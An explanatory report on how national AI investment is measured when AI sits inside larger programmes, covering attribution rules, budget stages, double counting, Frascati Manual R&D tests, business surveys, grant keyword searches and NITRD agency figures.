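# Measuring national investment in AI when it is part of larger programmes

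## What national investment in AI means and why it is hard to count

National investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money a country puts into developing, buying and using AI over some period. Some people count only the government's money, while others count the whole economy's. Governments set targets for these totals and compare them with those of their rivals. Much of the money goes into weapons, hospital computer systems, research grants and cloud contracts that include AI as one component among many. Embedded AI is AI funded in this way, as part of a larger programme and without a separate budget line or contract. Any national total depends heavily on how analysts treat embedded AI.

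Estimates for the United States in 2023 differ by a factor of more than 150, depending on what is counted. Federal agencies reported to NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, $1.9 billion of research and development (R&D) mainly about AI. Including AI work within research mainly about something else, such as robotics, raises NITRD's figure to $3.1 billion. The running totals of federal AI grants and contracts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, imply about $4.9 billion. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the OECD and the European Commission, puts American AI R&D at €90 billion, about €23 billion of it public. Its total, which also includes software, databases, computers and telecommunications equipment, is €314 billion.

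The totals differ, even without arithmetical errors, because the sources count different things. NITRD collects what agencies report as research and leaves out ordinary purchases. It also describes its series as nondefense, although its list of contributors includes several Defense Department bodies, such as the Missile Defense Agency. Stanford HAI adds up grants and contracts, including defence contracts. Fonteneau and colleagues start from economy-wide investment and multiply it by an AI share taken largely from patents.

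An invented case makes the choices easier to follow. A defence ministry runs a programme for an autonomous drone that costs 1,000 million in whatever currency the reader prefers. Airframes take 600 million, sensors and radios 200, autonomy software 100, data and computing for that software 40, testing of the autonomy 30, and operations 30. How much has the country invested in AI? (All later figures for the drone are in millions too.)

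### What counts as AI

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets many statistical standards, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

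Software that picks a landing site from camera images clearly qualifies. A stabiliser that keeps the drone level by solving a fixed equation is a borderline case, and two offices in the same ministry could classify it differently. It is also unclear where the "system" ends, because the autonomy software cannot work without cameras and a processor, so someone could reasonably treat part of the 200 for sensors as AI. The 2025 version of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, defines AI differently, as a computer program that emulates human recognition, reasoning and communication, which would exclude the cameras.

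Even a perfect definition would settle only whether a given thing is AI, not how much of an invoice to count as AI spending. Fonteneau and colleagues say that one reason this spending is hard to isolate is that AI is mixed with other technologies, such as robotics.

NITRD classes research on general methods for machine vision as "core AI", along with chips optimised for neural networks. It puts research on robots and general work on neuromorphic computing, which is hardware modelled loosely on the brain, in other programme areas. NITRD calls the AI research in these other areas the "AI crosscut". In fiscal year 2023 the crosscut came to $1.2 billion, including $467 million under large-scale data management. Officials had to separate this AI spending from the rest of those programme areas, and it made up nearly 40% of the official American figure.

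### Whose money, and for what

A count of public investment covers what government spends, while a national count adds companies, universities and investors. Fonteneau and colleagues, however, use "public" for investment made by certain industries, namely public administration and defence, education, and health and social work. Their estimate therefore counts a private hospital's spending on AI as public and a state-owned railway's as private. Their figure of €23 billion for public AI R&D in the United States is not a measure of federal spending, however accurate it is.

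China presents the opposite difficulty, because what looks like private investment there can include state money. Stanford HAI warns that figures for private investment probably understate the Chinese total, since government guidance funds (state-backed investment funds) put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year over 24 years, so comparing the full sum with another country's figure for a single year would be misleading.

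The total also depends on whether the count is meant to cover research, purchases or use. A count of research would include the 100 for the drone's autonomy software, assuming the ministry is paying to develop it, and probably the 30 for testing. It would leave out all later orders for finished drones, which a count of purchases would include. A count of use would include part of the operating cost. The word "investment" is also ambiguous. Statisticians who compile national accounts reserve it for spending on assets with a working life of more than a year, which they call gross fixed capital formation, so the wages of people who fly or maintain the drone do not qualify. Fonteneau and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition, any allocation of resources to physical or intangible assets in expectation of future benefit. For EU countries they include the pay of AI specialists and some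 of the cost of training staff, but they leave out energy. Over half of their €314 billion for the United States is software and databases, which a count of research would mostly leave out.

### Annual sums and the stages of public spending

The period an investment figure covers matters as much as its purpose. The European Court of Auditors, in *EU Artificial Intelligence ambition* (2024), lists two EU targets for combined public and private investment: €20 billion in total over 2018–2020, and €20 billion a year over the following decade. The second target is three times as large per year. The European Commission's targets for the EU's own budget also went from a three-year total of €1.5 billion to €1 billion a year. This doubled the planned yearly amount, but a reader who missed the change in period would mistake it for a cut.

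Public money also passes through several stages, and officials can quote a figure at any of them. In the terms used by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses budgets for the US Congress, a legislature first gives an agency budget authority, usually through an appropriation. The agency then incurs an obligation, a legally binding commitment such as a signed contract. When the agency pays, the payment is an outlay. Agencies often have a limited time to commit the money, typically one or several years, and whatever they leave uncommitted lapses. A contract adds another figure, its ceiling or potential value, which is the most the government could pay if it used every option and placed every possible order.

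Suppose the legislature appropriates 400 in the drone's first year. The ministry signs contracts worth 250 and pays out 90 before the year ends. The contracts also include options for extra drones, which would raise their value to 1,600 if the ministry took up all of them. That is more than it plans to spend on the whole programme. A newspaper could report any of these four numbers as government "spending" on the drone, and none of them is a figure for AI alone. The same money can also appear as an appropriation in one year, an obligation in the next and an outlay in the year after, so someone who assembles a series from press releases may count it three times.

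Official tables also mix budget stages, though they label them. Excluding small supplements, NITRD gives an actual figure of $3.1 billion for fiscal 2023, $3.0 billion enacted by Congress for 2024 and $3.3 billion requested by the President for 2025. The apparent recovery in 2025 therefore compares a request with an enacted amount. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the latest request, $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026. American fiscal years also start on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so "2023" covers slightly different months in different sources.

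Stanford HAI keeps its American and European figures apart because the underlying records measure different things. American records show obligations transaction by transaction, and Stanford's analysts count an award's obligations only from the point at which AI first appears in it. European records typically show the ceiling, or maximum budget, for long-term purchasing arrangements such as framework agreements, which fix the terms of later orders. The Brookings Institution's totals for American AI contracts differ by billions of dollars depending on whether they count obligations or ceilings. Announcements are even less exact. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* notes that published figures may be actual expenditure, soft commitments, budget allocations or political plans covering several years.

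### The formula behind every total

Once someone has settled the definition, the scope, the period and the stage, any total has the same form:

**Total AI investment = Σ (programme cost × AI share)**

The sign Σ means "add up over all programmes". In most counts, the AI share is a number between 0 and 1, and it is 1 for a laboratory that works only on AI. Programme costs are usually on record, except for secret programmes. It is harder to know which programmes contain AI and what share to give each. Every method of measurement is a way to find the programmes, estimate the share, or both.

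A keyword search through contract records finds AI programmes but does little to estimate how much of each is AI. The analyst keeps every contract whose description mentions AI and, in the simplest version, counts its full value as AI (a share of 1). With an AI intensity coefficient, the analyst skips the search and multiplies a broad total, such as all national spending on software, by an AI share estimated from a proxy such as patents. When agencies report their own AI research, their officials decide both which projects to include and how much of each to count. Officials also make both decisions when they use budget tags, which label budget items as wholly or partly AI.

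The two kinds of error can cancel, which makes a bad method hard to spot from its total. Suppose there are ten programmes identical to the drone, each with 170 of identifiable AI spending, or 1,700 altogether. If the word "AI" appears in four of the contract descriptions, the keyword search returns 4,000. If it appears in two, the search returns 2,000, which is close to the true total even though the analyst has overstated two programmes almost sixfold and missed the other eight. A clerk may also word the descriptions differently next year, and the total will jump even if the purchases stay the same.

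### Attribution rules

An attribution rule decides how much of a programme's cost counts as AI. Applied to the single drone programme, the common rules give these results:

| Method | Calculation | AI spending (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | the full cost | 1,000 |
| Identifiable parts | 100 + 40 + 30 | 170 |
| Extra cost due to AI | 1,000 − 880 | 120 |
| Fixed share | 8% of 1,000 | 80 |
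| Keyword search | the full cost if the record mentions AI, otherwise nothing | 1,000 or 0 |

Counting the whole programme makes sense as a way to find out how much money depends on AI working. If the autonomy fails, the ministry has spent 1,000 million on drones that cannot do their job. But the total is a very poor measure of the resources going into AI, since most of the money buys airframes.

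The identifiable parts are the software, its data and computing, and its testing. This is probably what most people have in mind when they ask what a government spends on AI. Counting these parts requires a cost breakdown, which the contractor may regard as a trade secret, and deciding what to include is still a matter of judgement. If half the sensors are on board only because the autonomy software needs them, including those sensors raises the total from 170 to 270. Whether the 30 for testing also counts as spending on AI safety depends on the definition of AI safety, which people dispute even more than the definition of AI.

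To find the extra cost of AI, the analyst has to estimate what the drone would cost without it. A remotely piloted version would need 50 million of control software instead of the 170 million of AI, so it would cost 880 million and the extra cost of AI would be 120 million. This assumes that other costs stay the same, but remote drones need pilots, who might raise the operating cost from 30 million to 160 million. The remote version would then cost 1,010 million, and the extra cost of AI would be minus 10 million. That figure correctly describes what the decision to use AI cost the ministry, but it is absurd as a measure of AI investment, because the engineers still spent 170 million building and testing the AI.

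The 8% used for the fixed share is an invented example, but an analyst might take such a figure from AI's share of patents. Applying a fixed share requires no cost breakdown or reading of contracts, so the method suits comparisons between many countries. However, it also counts 80 as AI investment for a drone that contains no AI. These errors may average out over thousands of programmes if the proxy is right on average, but an analyst can't check that without a detailed sample for comparison.

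The keyword search applies the whole-programme rule to whatever it finds. The result is 1,000 if the contract reads "autonomous drone using artificial intelligence", but 0 if it reads "unmanned aircraft, third production lot".

### Double counting between funder and performer

Statisticians distinguish the funder, who pays for a piece of work, from the performer, who carries it out. The two can both report the same money. Suppose the ministry uses the identifiable-parts rule and reports 170 of public AI spending, while the company that writes the autonomy software reports 100 of AI development in its own accounts. Someone who adds "public" and "private" investment gets 270, though only 170 was spent on AI, because the company's 100 came from the ministry. Subcontracts can add to the double counting. If the software company pays a cloud provider 25 out of its 100 and the provider also reports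 that sum, the total rises to 295.

Counting everything from one end, either what all funders paid out or what all performers spent, avoids including the same money twice. This is awkward when the public figures come from a budget office and the private ones from company surveys. The American figures for 2023 cannot be added together without risking double counting, because a federal grant for machine-vision research at a university can appear in both NITRD's $3.1 billion and Stanford HAI's $4.9 billion. In principle, the grant also belongs in Fonteneau and colleagues' €23 billion, because they class both education and public administration as public.

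## Research and development statistics under the Frascati Manual

Official research statistics count R&D money once from the funders' side and once from the performers' side, and keep the two totals separate to avoid double counting. The rules come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for defining and counting R&D. The manual is named after the Italian town where experts met in 1963 to discuss the first version.

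To count R&D by performer, statisticians ask companies, universities, government laboratories and non-profit bodies how much they spent on in-house R&D and who paid for it. Each piece of work is counted once, under whoever did it. To count R&D by funder, officials add up the sums set aside for it in the government's budget. The total is called government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD). GBARD figures come out earlier because the budget is set before the work starts, but they record planned spending and include money for research done abroad. If the drone ministry sets aside 120 for R&D this year and its contractors spend 85 of it, GBARD will show 120 and the count by performer will show 85, and both figures will be correct.

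*Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson, 2026) reports that government R&D budgets across OECD countries fell by 2.7% in real terms in 2025, the second yearly fall in a row, while the largest corporate spenders increased their R&D. Those totals don't show whether government funding for AI research rose or fell, because the Frascati Manual's classifications have no category for AI.

### Where AI lands in the tables

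Statisticians can sort R&D by field, using the manual's six broad fields and 42 narrower ones. Biotechnology has four of the narrow fields (environmental, industrial, medical and agricultural) and nanotechnology has one, so an analyst can add up the biotechnology rows. AI has no field of its own. General work on machine learning belongs under computer and information sciences, together with databases and programming languages. R&D on a system that analyses hospital scans could go there too, or under clinical medicine or medical engineering. The OECD left the list open to revision after 2015, so it could add AI without rewriting the rest of the manual.

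GBARD has its own classification, which groups research by purpose, or socio-economic objective. Its 14 headings include health, energy, agriculture and defence. AI research for hospitals therefore goes under health, research on AI for missile guidance under defence, and machine learning research that a university funds from its general government grant under the general advancement of knowledge. Identifying the AI funding requires examining the individual projects under each heading, so some analysts search grant abstracts for AI terms instead.

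### The five tests

R&D, in the manual's definition, is creative and systematic work done to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. The manual's second chapter, the OECD's *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), sets five tests, and an activity has to pass all of them:

- It is novel. For a company, this means aiming at findings that its industry does not already use. Copying or reverse-engineering a rival's model fails, however much it costs.
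- It is creative, in the sense that it rests on original ideas and goes beyond routine changes.
- It is uncertain. At the start, nobody can be sure of the result, or at least of the time and money needed to reach it.
- It is systematic: someone has planned it, budgeted for it and kept records.
- It is transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers could build on the results, even if only inside the same company.

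Reproducibility is rarely a problem for software, because the code itself preserves the result. Most of the difficulty is in applying the criteria of novelty, creativity and uncertainty, according to the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft Frascati Manual annex that covers machine learning. The uncertainty has to be scientific or technical, so commercial uncertainty, such as whether anyone will pay for a company's chatbot, does not count.

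In its creativity test, the 2015 manual treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires every R&D project to involve a researcher. A literal reading would exclude a project carried out entirely by AI agents.

Work that passes the tests falls into one of three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular use in view, such as a study of why large neural networks generalise to examples they have not seen. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a practical aim, such as a new way to detect tumours in scans. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces some more, to create or improve products or processes. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal body in charge of these figures, reports that basic research made up 15% of US R&D in 2023 and applied research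 19%. Experimental development, the type hardest to tell apart from ordinary engineering, made up the other two thirds or so.

### AI work under the tests

In most cases, the OECD's draft classes the design and training of a model, which engineers often call "research", as experimental development at best, because most teams apply models from existing libraries to their own data. A developer that trains a model on a new design without knowing whether it will work has a much stronger case for counting the work as R&D.

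Even a modest project can qualify as R&D. Australia's guidance on its R&D tax incentive includes the example of a hypothetical company that trains a model to predict soil moisture from satellite images and weather data. No expert could know beforehand which combination of variables would work, so the repeated rounds of training and testing count as R&D. Tax rules don't always match the statistical definition, but they influence the records companies keep and may then use to fill in the statistical survey.

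Fine-tuning a bought model usually does not count as R&D under the Frascati Manual. A hospital might, for example, buy a language model and train it further on its own letters so that it can draft discharge notes. The manual excludes customising a product for a particular use, unless the work adds knowledge that significantly improves the base program. A new use for existing software is also not an advance in itself. A team that invented a cheaper fine-tuning method and tested it on the same letters could count its work as R&D, even though the invoices for the two projects might look identical.

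Data labelling counts as R&D only when it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. If a hospital also uses its labelled scans in daily work, the OECD's draft would exclude the cost of labelling them.

Rent for computing power counts as R&D spending only when the computers are used for R&D. The drone's software company pays a cloud provider 25 out of its 100. If the software is an R&D project, the company reports the full 100 and the cloud provider reports nothing because it has done no research, so the total stays at 100. The company could not count the rent if it used the computers to answer customers' questions. An AI developer that trains new models and serves customers on the same processors has to split the bill between the two uses, and an outsider has little chance of checking the split.

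Evaluating a model before release counts as R&D only in some cases. The OECD's draft compares it with phase 3 clinical trials, the last trials before a drug's approval, which the Frascati Manual treats as R&D by convention. For AI, the answer depends on whether the research needs the evaluation and on what kind of uncertainty it resolves. British tax officials apply a clearer rule, under which testing counts if the results feed back into development, but not if it only confirms that the product works. A team that looks for dangerous behaviour in order to change the training would qualify more easily than one that checks a finished model against legal requirements. The manual also excludes routine tests, even when R&D staff run them.

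Operating a model is normally not R&D. The draft compares deployment to phase 4 trials, which continue after a drug is on the market and count as R&D only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. Monitoring and maintenance are the activities most strongly presumed not to be R&D, unless the developer has to rebuild the model from the start.

Routine software development, meaning new code written with known methods, fails the tests on its own but counts if it is a necessary part of a larger project that passes them. The total therefore depends on where someone draws the project's boundary. In the drone example, suppose that 60 of the 100 for autonomy software pays for a new way of landing and 40 for ordinary code that connects it to the radio and the displays. Of the 40 for data and computing, 10 supports live missions. Of the 30 for testing, 10 pays only for certifying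 the finished version.

| Item | AI cost | All the software is one R&D project | Only the landing system is an R&D project |
|---|---|---|---|
| New landing software | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ordinary connecting code | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Data and computing | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Testing | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 150 | 110 |

The ministry could defend either total. 150 would be easier to defend if the landing system could not be developed without the connecting code, and 110 if the code would also have gone into a drone that lands by remote control. Government budget allocations for R&D (GBARD) would not show either total separately, because they would include it under defence with any R&D on the airframe.

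These judgements may also change as tools improve. According to the OECD's draft, automation could turn much of machine learning development into routine work, which might not qualify as R&D. Spending on building models could then grow while the part that counts as R&D shrinks.

### Where development ends and engineering begins

Experimental development is narrower than product development, which runs from the first idea to the sale. Experimental development ends when the work no longer meets the five tests, and in defence it is hard to tell when that happens. The manual uses the term pre-production development for non-experimental work on a defence or aerospace system before it goes into production, and excludes it from R&D.

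The OECD's example is a fighter bomber that has reached flight testing. The air force may need up to ten more airframes to integrate the aircraft into its air defence system. Much of this integration work is still experimental development, because engineers are combining parts that nobody has combined in this setting before. Once the system works, the manufacturer may build a small batch for operational trials, which is pre-production development. If the trials reveal a problem that takes new research to solve, that extra work counts as R&D again, as "feedback R&D". The OECD concedes that deciding where R&D ends takes "engineering judgement" and that the organisations involved in large projects often cannot separate R&D from other work.

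For an expensive first-of-its-kind object, such as an icebreaker that crews will use for real work as well as tests, the manual counts only the additional cost due to its experimental nature as R&D. This is the extra-cost rule applied to research instead of AI, and it has the same weakness.

The R&D total for American defence depends heavily on which late-stage work is counted. The Pentagon's budget heading for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) covers research and much of the later engineering. Part of that money goes to operational systems development, which includes upgrades to equipment already in service. Official statistics counted this work as R&D until the late 2010s but now exclude it. An analyst who treats all RDT&E as R&D therefore gets a larger total than the official one, and a series that spans the change shows a drop even if every programme's funding stayed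 the same. The change matters particularly for AI because the military can add AI to aircraft it already flies. If the Pentagon books the new software as an upgrade, the official R&D total can omit it, even if engineers wrote it from scratch.

### Asking companies directly

Since the standard tables have no row for AI, some statisticians ask companies about it. NCSES has done so in two surveys it runs with the Census Bureau. The Annual Business Survey, which includes firms with as few as one employee, asks whether a company performs or funds AI R&D. The Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey has asked companies with ten or more employees for the amount spent on AI R&D.

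In 2021, 1% of American businesses reported AI R&D, according to the NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*. The share was 21% among software publishers and 6% among makers of computers and electronics. Companies with ten or more employees performed $29 billion of AI R&D that year. Those with at least 250 employees made up 12% of the companies active in AI R&D but accounted for 89% of its value, while those with 10 to 49 employees made up 66% of the companies and accounted for 4% of the value.

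The $29 billion was less than 5% of all business R&D, whereas companies attributed nearly 43% of their R&D to software. The wording of the software question helps to explain the large share. NCSES asked what percentage of a company's R&D was for "software products or software embedded in other projects or products". It told respondents to include the total cost of any R&D project with software applications, even if it also had other applications. Under this whole-programme rule, a carmaker that develops a new engine with its own control software reports the entire engine project as software R&D. NCSES warned that the answers to this question and the three after it could add up to more than 100%. AI is another of the survey's "technology focus areas", and if companies answered for AI on the same principle, the $29 billion includes a good deal of work that is not AI.

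*A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites an earlier NCSES estimate of $9 billion for business AI R&D. The increase to $29 billion may not all be new research. The article notes that survey definitions can become obsolete while statisticians are still testing them, and companies may also have started to call more of their existing work AI.

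Non-response is a more immediate problem. The NCSES table *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* for 2022 shows $1.4 billion of AI R&D in computer systems design and $2.7 billion in scientific research services, or 6% to 7% of all R&D in each industry. NCSES flags both AI figures because more than half of each estimate comes from filling in or reweighting for missing answers. It does not flag the $22.5 billion figure for all R&D in computer systems design. Companies seem to know their total R&D spending much better than they know how much of it goes to AI.

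The table also shows that customers, government agencies and other outside funders paid for $1.9 billion of the $2.7 billion in research services. A survey that did not ask who paid could count that $1.9 billion twice.

R&D spending is concentrated in large companies, so one respondent's interpretation of the definition can change the national total. Amazon has declined to separate R&D in its financial reports, telling the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it researches, develops and maintains products simultaneously and that any dividing line "would be imprecise". Amazon may answer confidential surveys differently, but the OECD treats the case as a possible sign of a wider problem, in which companies report all their technology work as R&D or do not reply at all. Corrections can also make figures from different years incomparable. Some American companies removed spending that did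 not meet the definition of R&D when the 2023 data were collected, so NCSES's figures for 2023 and 2024 are not comparable with those for earlier years.

The last BERD Survey covered 2024, and the Annual Business Survey has taken over its questions, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)*. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) reports that companies' AI-related R&D spending is surging, so it will be difficult to tell how much of any jump in the next figures is due to the new questionnaire.

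Even so, $29 billion is a useful check on estimates that don't rely on surveys. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate American AI R&D outside their "public" industries at about €67 billion for 2023. Two years of rapid growth could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### OECD guidance since 2025

The OECD released its draft annex on software, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement*, in February 2025 and took comments until the end of March. In June it published the final version under the same title as complementary guidance to the 2015 manual. The guidance helps statisticians apply the five tests to machine learning but does not create a category for AI. The draft explicitly excludes how to measure AI's role in R&D. For software, it recommends occasional survey questions that let the same project count under several technologies, and it offers a model question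 on how much of a company's R&D goes into new software and databases.

The working party responsible for the draft did not plan a full revision of the manual. It left open the basic question of whether a requirement of scientific or technical uncertainty, written largely with physical products in mind, suits software that changes how people live and work. It suggested addressing this question at the Blue Sky Forum, a meeting on science statistics that the OECD holds every ten years, or in a future major update. The OECD scheduled the fourth forum for September 2026 in Paris, partly to reassess measurement methods. The 2015 edition remains the standard for now.

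### What R&D statistics leave out

The manual's great advantage is that many countries have followed it for decades. French and Japanese figures for business R&D, for example, use the same five tests and the same rule about who reports subcontracted work. No other source of AI figures is as comparable across countries. Software figures are less comparable because national tax authorities give companies different advice about what qualifies.

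R&D statistics cover only the creation of new knowledge. The manual deliberately excludes buying finished AI systems, putting them into service and training staff to use them. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate that more than 70% of American AI investment lies outside R&D. National accountants also treat R&D as only one of several capital assets.

R&D statistics can leave out most of the AI spending in a country that mostly buys its AI from abroad. If its hospitals spend 500 million a year on licensed diagnostic systems and train every radiologist to use them, none of this spending counts as R&D. The statistics would include the full 2 million that a university team spends on developing a new diagnostic method, even if the method fails and no hospital uses it.

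## Finding AI in research grants and agency budgets

Research statistics have no separate category for AI, so analysts have to estimate public spending on AI research by adding up smaller units. They can read the descriptions of individual grants and pick out the ones about AI, or rely on officials to report how much of each budget goes to AI. Reading the grants makes outsiders less dependent on the government's own labels. Officials know details of their programmes that aren't in the grant descriptions, but their figures involve more guesswork than is apparent from the published tables.

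### The Fundstat study

Fundstat is an OECD project that analyses government research funding grant by grant. Izumi Yamashita and colleagues reported its first trial in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (2021). They counted a project as AI-related if it developed AI tools or used existing ones to make a new contribution to another field, such as medicine.

To find these projects, they needed a list of telltale words. *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, the OECD's summary of the study, describes how they made it:

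1. They merged two existing lists of AI terms, one from the subject headings of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one from an earlier research paper.
2. They used a standard model called word2vec to turn each term into a vector, a series of numbers that reflects how writers use the term. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.
3. They did the same for the words in a collection of AI journals. Words with vectors very close to those of the listed terms became candidates for the list.
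4. They removed candidates that were too ambiguous.
5. They repeated the search and the pruning on the funding agencies' own databases, to pick up the vocabulary of grant applicants.
6. They divided the final list into core terms, such as "machine learning", and non-core terms with a double meaning. "Neural network" is non-core because it can also refer to brain cells.

A project counted as AI if its abstract contained at least one core term or at least two non-core terms. Non-core terms are ambiguous, so requiring two of them excludes a study of neural networks in mice unless its abstract contains another such term.

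The OECD team applied the list to 13 funding databases from eight countries and the EU. The databases included those of NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the United States, Japan's medical research agency and the EU's research programmes. Some funders do not publish their databases, so the OECD can send them its code to run, and they return only the results.

AI-related funding in the 13 databases rose from $207 million in 2001 to nearly $3.6 billion in 2019. Some of this seventeen-fold increase is due to databases that don't cover the early years. Without the four that had the shortest or least compatible records, funding rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018, or about 15% a year. *EU, NIH, NSF are the world’s largest public funders of artificial intelligence* (Science|Business, 2021) notes that inflation accounts for part of the growth, since the figures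 are in current prices. NIH and NSF, both American agencies, provided over three quarters of all the AI money found, so the total mostly reflects their decisions.

These figures are now out of date, and they never covered all public AI research. A database of project grants leaves out machine learning work that a professor does on a salary from the university's general funds. But the search classifies each project as either AI or not AI, so the total includes all of a large cancer grant even if only one of its teams uses AI.

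Word lists also go out of date. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes, describes an "AI effect" in which people stop calling a technique AI once it is common and well understood. Researchers who use such a technique may not mention AI in their abstracts.

### How small errors change the total

Two measures describe how well a search works. Precision is the share of the flagged grants that really are about AI. Recall is the share of all AI grants that the search flags. If all grants are the same size, the two measures determine the estimate:

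**Estimated total = true total × recall ÷ precision**

Suppose an agency awards 10,000 grants of 1 million each, and 500 of them are for AI. A search flags 80% of the AI grants and, by mistake, 2% of the others. It finds 400 AI grants and 190 others, so the analyst reports 590 million instead of 500 million. The total is 18% too high even though the search missed 100 AI grants, because there are 19 other grants for every AI grant, and wrongly flagging just 2% of them more than offsets the ones missed.

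The next table applies the same search to agencies with different numbers of AI grants.

| AI grants out of 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Estimated total (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 198 | 29% | 278 | +178% |
| 500 | 400 | 190 | 68% | 590 | +18% |
| 1,500 | 1,200 | 170 | 88% | 1,370 | −9% |

If the rows were successive decades at one agency, AI funding would have grown fifteen-fold, but the analyst would report less than five-fold growth. Fundstat's trend could have the same bias. If its error rates stayed constant, the early totals are too high relative to the later ones and the real increase was steeper. But applicants may have become keener to mention AI, which would make the measured increase too steep.

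Low shares like those in the table are realistic. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the President's budget for fiscal 2026 included $181.4 billion for R&D. The official figure for AI research in the same budget is $2.8 billion, about 1.6% of the R&D total. AI's share was much higher at some agencies. The OECD team estimated that it was between 10% and 15% of NSF's research funding in 2019.

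Precision is fairly easy to check, because an analyst only has to read what the search flagged. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, searched 40,514 American notices inviting grant applications, from 2009 to 2024, and found AI terms in 633 of them. They read all 633 and kept 407, a precision of 64%. Some of the discarded notices mentioned machine learning only in a standard appendix. The 64% is a share of notices, and precision measured in money could be quite different if the discarded notices offered unusually large or small grants.

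Recall is harder to check because the missing grants are scattered among thousands of irrelevant ones. In the example with 500 AI grants, the search leaves 9,410 grants unflagged, and 100 of these are for AI. An analyst who reads a random 200 of the unflagged grants would find about two AI grants on average. The analyst has roughly a one in eight chance of finding none, and might then conclude that the search had missed nothing.

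Recall also depends on which document the analyst searches. Bateyko and Levy compared the full notices with the short summaries on the government's grants website and with federal spending records. They found mentions of AI in the notices that were missing from both. An analyst who searches only the spending records can't find these grants by using a better list of search terms.

Some AI spending is not mentioned even in the full notice, so searching a grant's stated purpose will not find it. Bateyko and Levy describe a US housing department programme that gave public housing officials money to reduce crime and let them spend it on security cameras. Some recipients used the cameras with facial recognition to track their tenants. The programme's rules did not ban this, and the department learned of it from press reports.

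### Language models as classifiers

A language model can judge a whole description against a definition instead of matching words. It should have little trouble telling a mouse's neural network from an artificial one, or ignoring a standard appendix. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used language models, with people involved in the process, to classify and summarise descriptions of 58,746 NIH-funded projects, far more than a small team could read closely.

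The OECD has also moved beyond word lists, but has not yet used the newer methods to produce an AI total. *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19* (Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues, 2023) used automatic classification to find pandemic research in Fundstat. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on researchers' own judgements of how far their work served the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The same approach could work for AI, since researchers are well placed to judge whether AI is central to their projects. A classifier trained on their answers could give each project a degree of relevance instead of a yes or no.

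A better classifier can still give a worse estimate of investment. If almost every biologist uses AI for something, a classifier that finds every grant involving AI and counts each in full would return nearly the entire biology budget. A crude keyword search might come closer to the true amount by missing projects in which AI plays a minor part, but only by luck. The classifier would have to estimate how much of each project's budget goes to AI, and few grant descriptions include enough detail about costs. Analysts who switch to a newer model also need to reclassify earlier years, or some of the growth they report may come from the switch.

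NIH has used text mining to sort its projects since 2008. Its experts choose the terms that define each of 332 research areas, and software matches projects to them. AI and machine learning became a category in fiscal 2019. By 2023, its funding had grown by 233% after inflation, while NIH's whole budget had grown by 12%. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) warns that the agency does not budget by category and that one project can belong to several. A grant for AI that detects breast cancer can count under both AI and breast cancer, so adding the categories together would count some projects more than once.

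### What American agencies report

The official American figures rest on the agencies' own reports, including their estimates of the "AI crosscut" in the 11 programme areas that are not mainly about AI. The latest figures from NITRD are from May 2026:

| Millions of dollars | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI programme area | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
| AI inside other areas | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
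| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The one-third fall in 2026 is in what the President requested in May 2025, not in what agencies spent. NITRD says that actual amounts in high-priority areas tend to exceed requests. Its figures for past years also change. For fiscal 2024, it earlier reported $3.0 billion, based on the enacted budget, and now reports $3.9 billion. The earlier figure left out supplementary funds, but the 2024 tables show only about $224 million of these for all purposes, including AI, which explains at most a quarter of the difference.

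NITRD publishes both the full funding of each area and the AI part of it, and dividing one by the other suggests how agencies arrive at their numbers. NIH's shares hardly change. In all three years, AI makes up 40.3% of its research on large-scale data, 37.7% of its research on how people interact with computers, and 24.3% of its high-capability computing infrastructure and applications. Yet NIH's total computing research funding falls by 41% between the 2025 estimate and the 2026 request. NIH probably worked out its AI shares once and then applied them to each year's budget.

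This is a reasonable way to prepare a forecast, but the resulting figures can't show whether NIH's research is moving towards AI. NIH reported $980 million of AI investment within other areas for 2024, a quarter of the official total.

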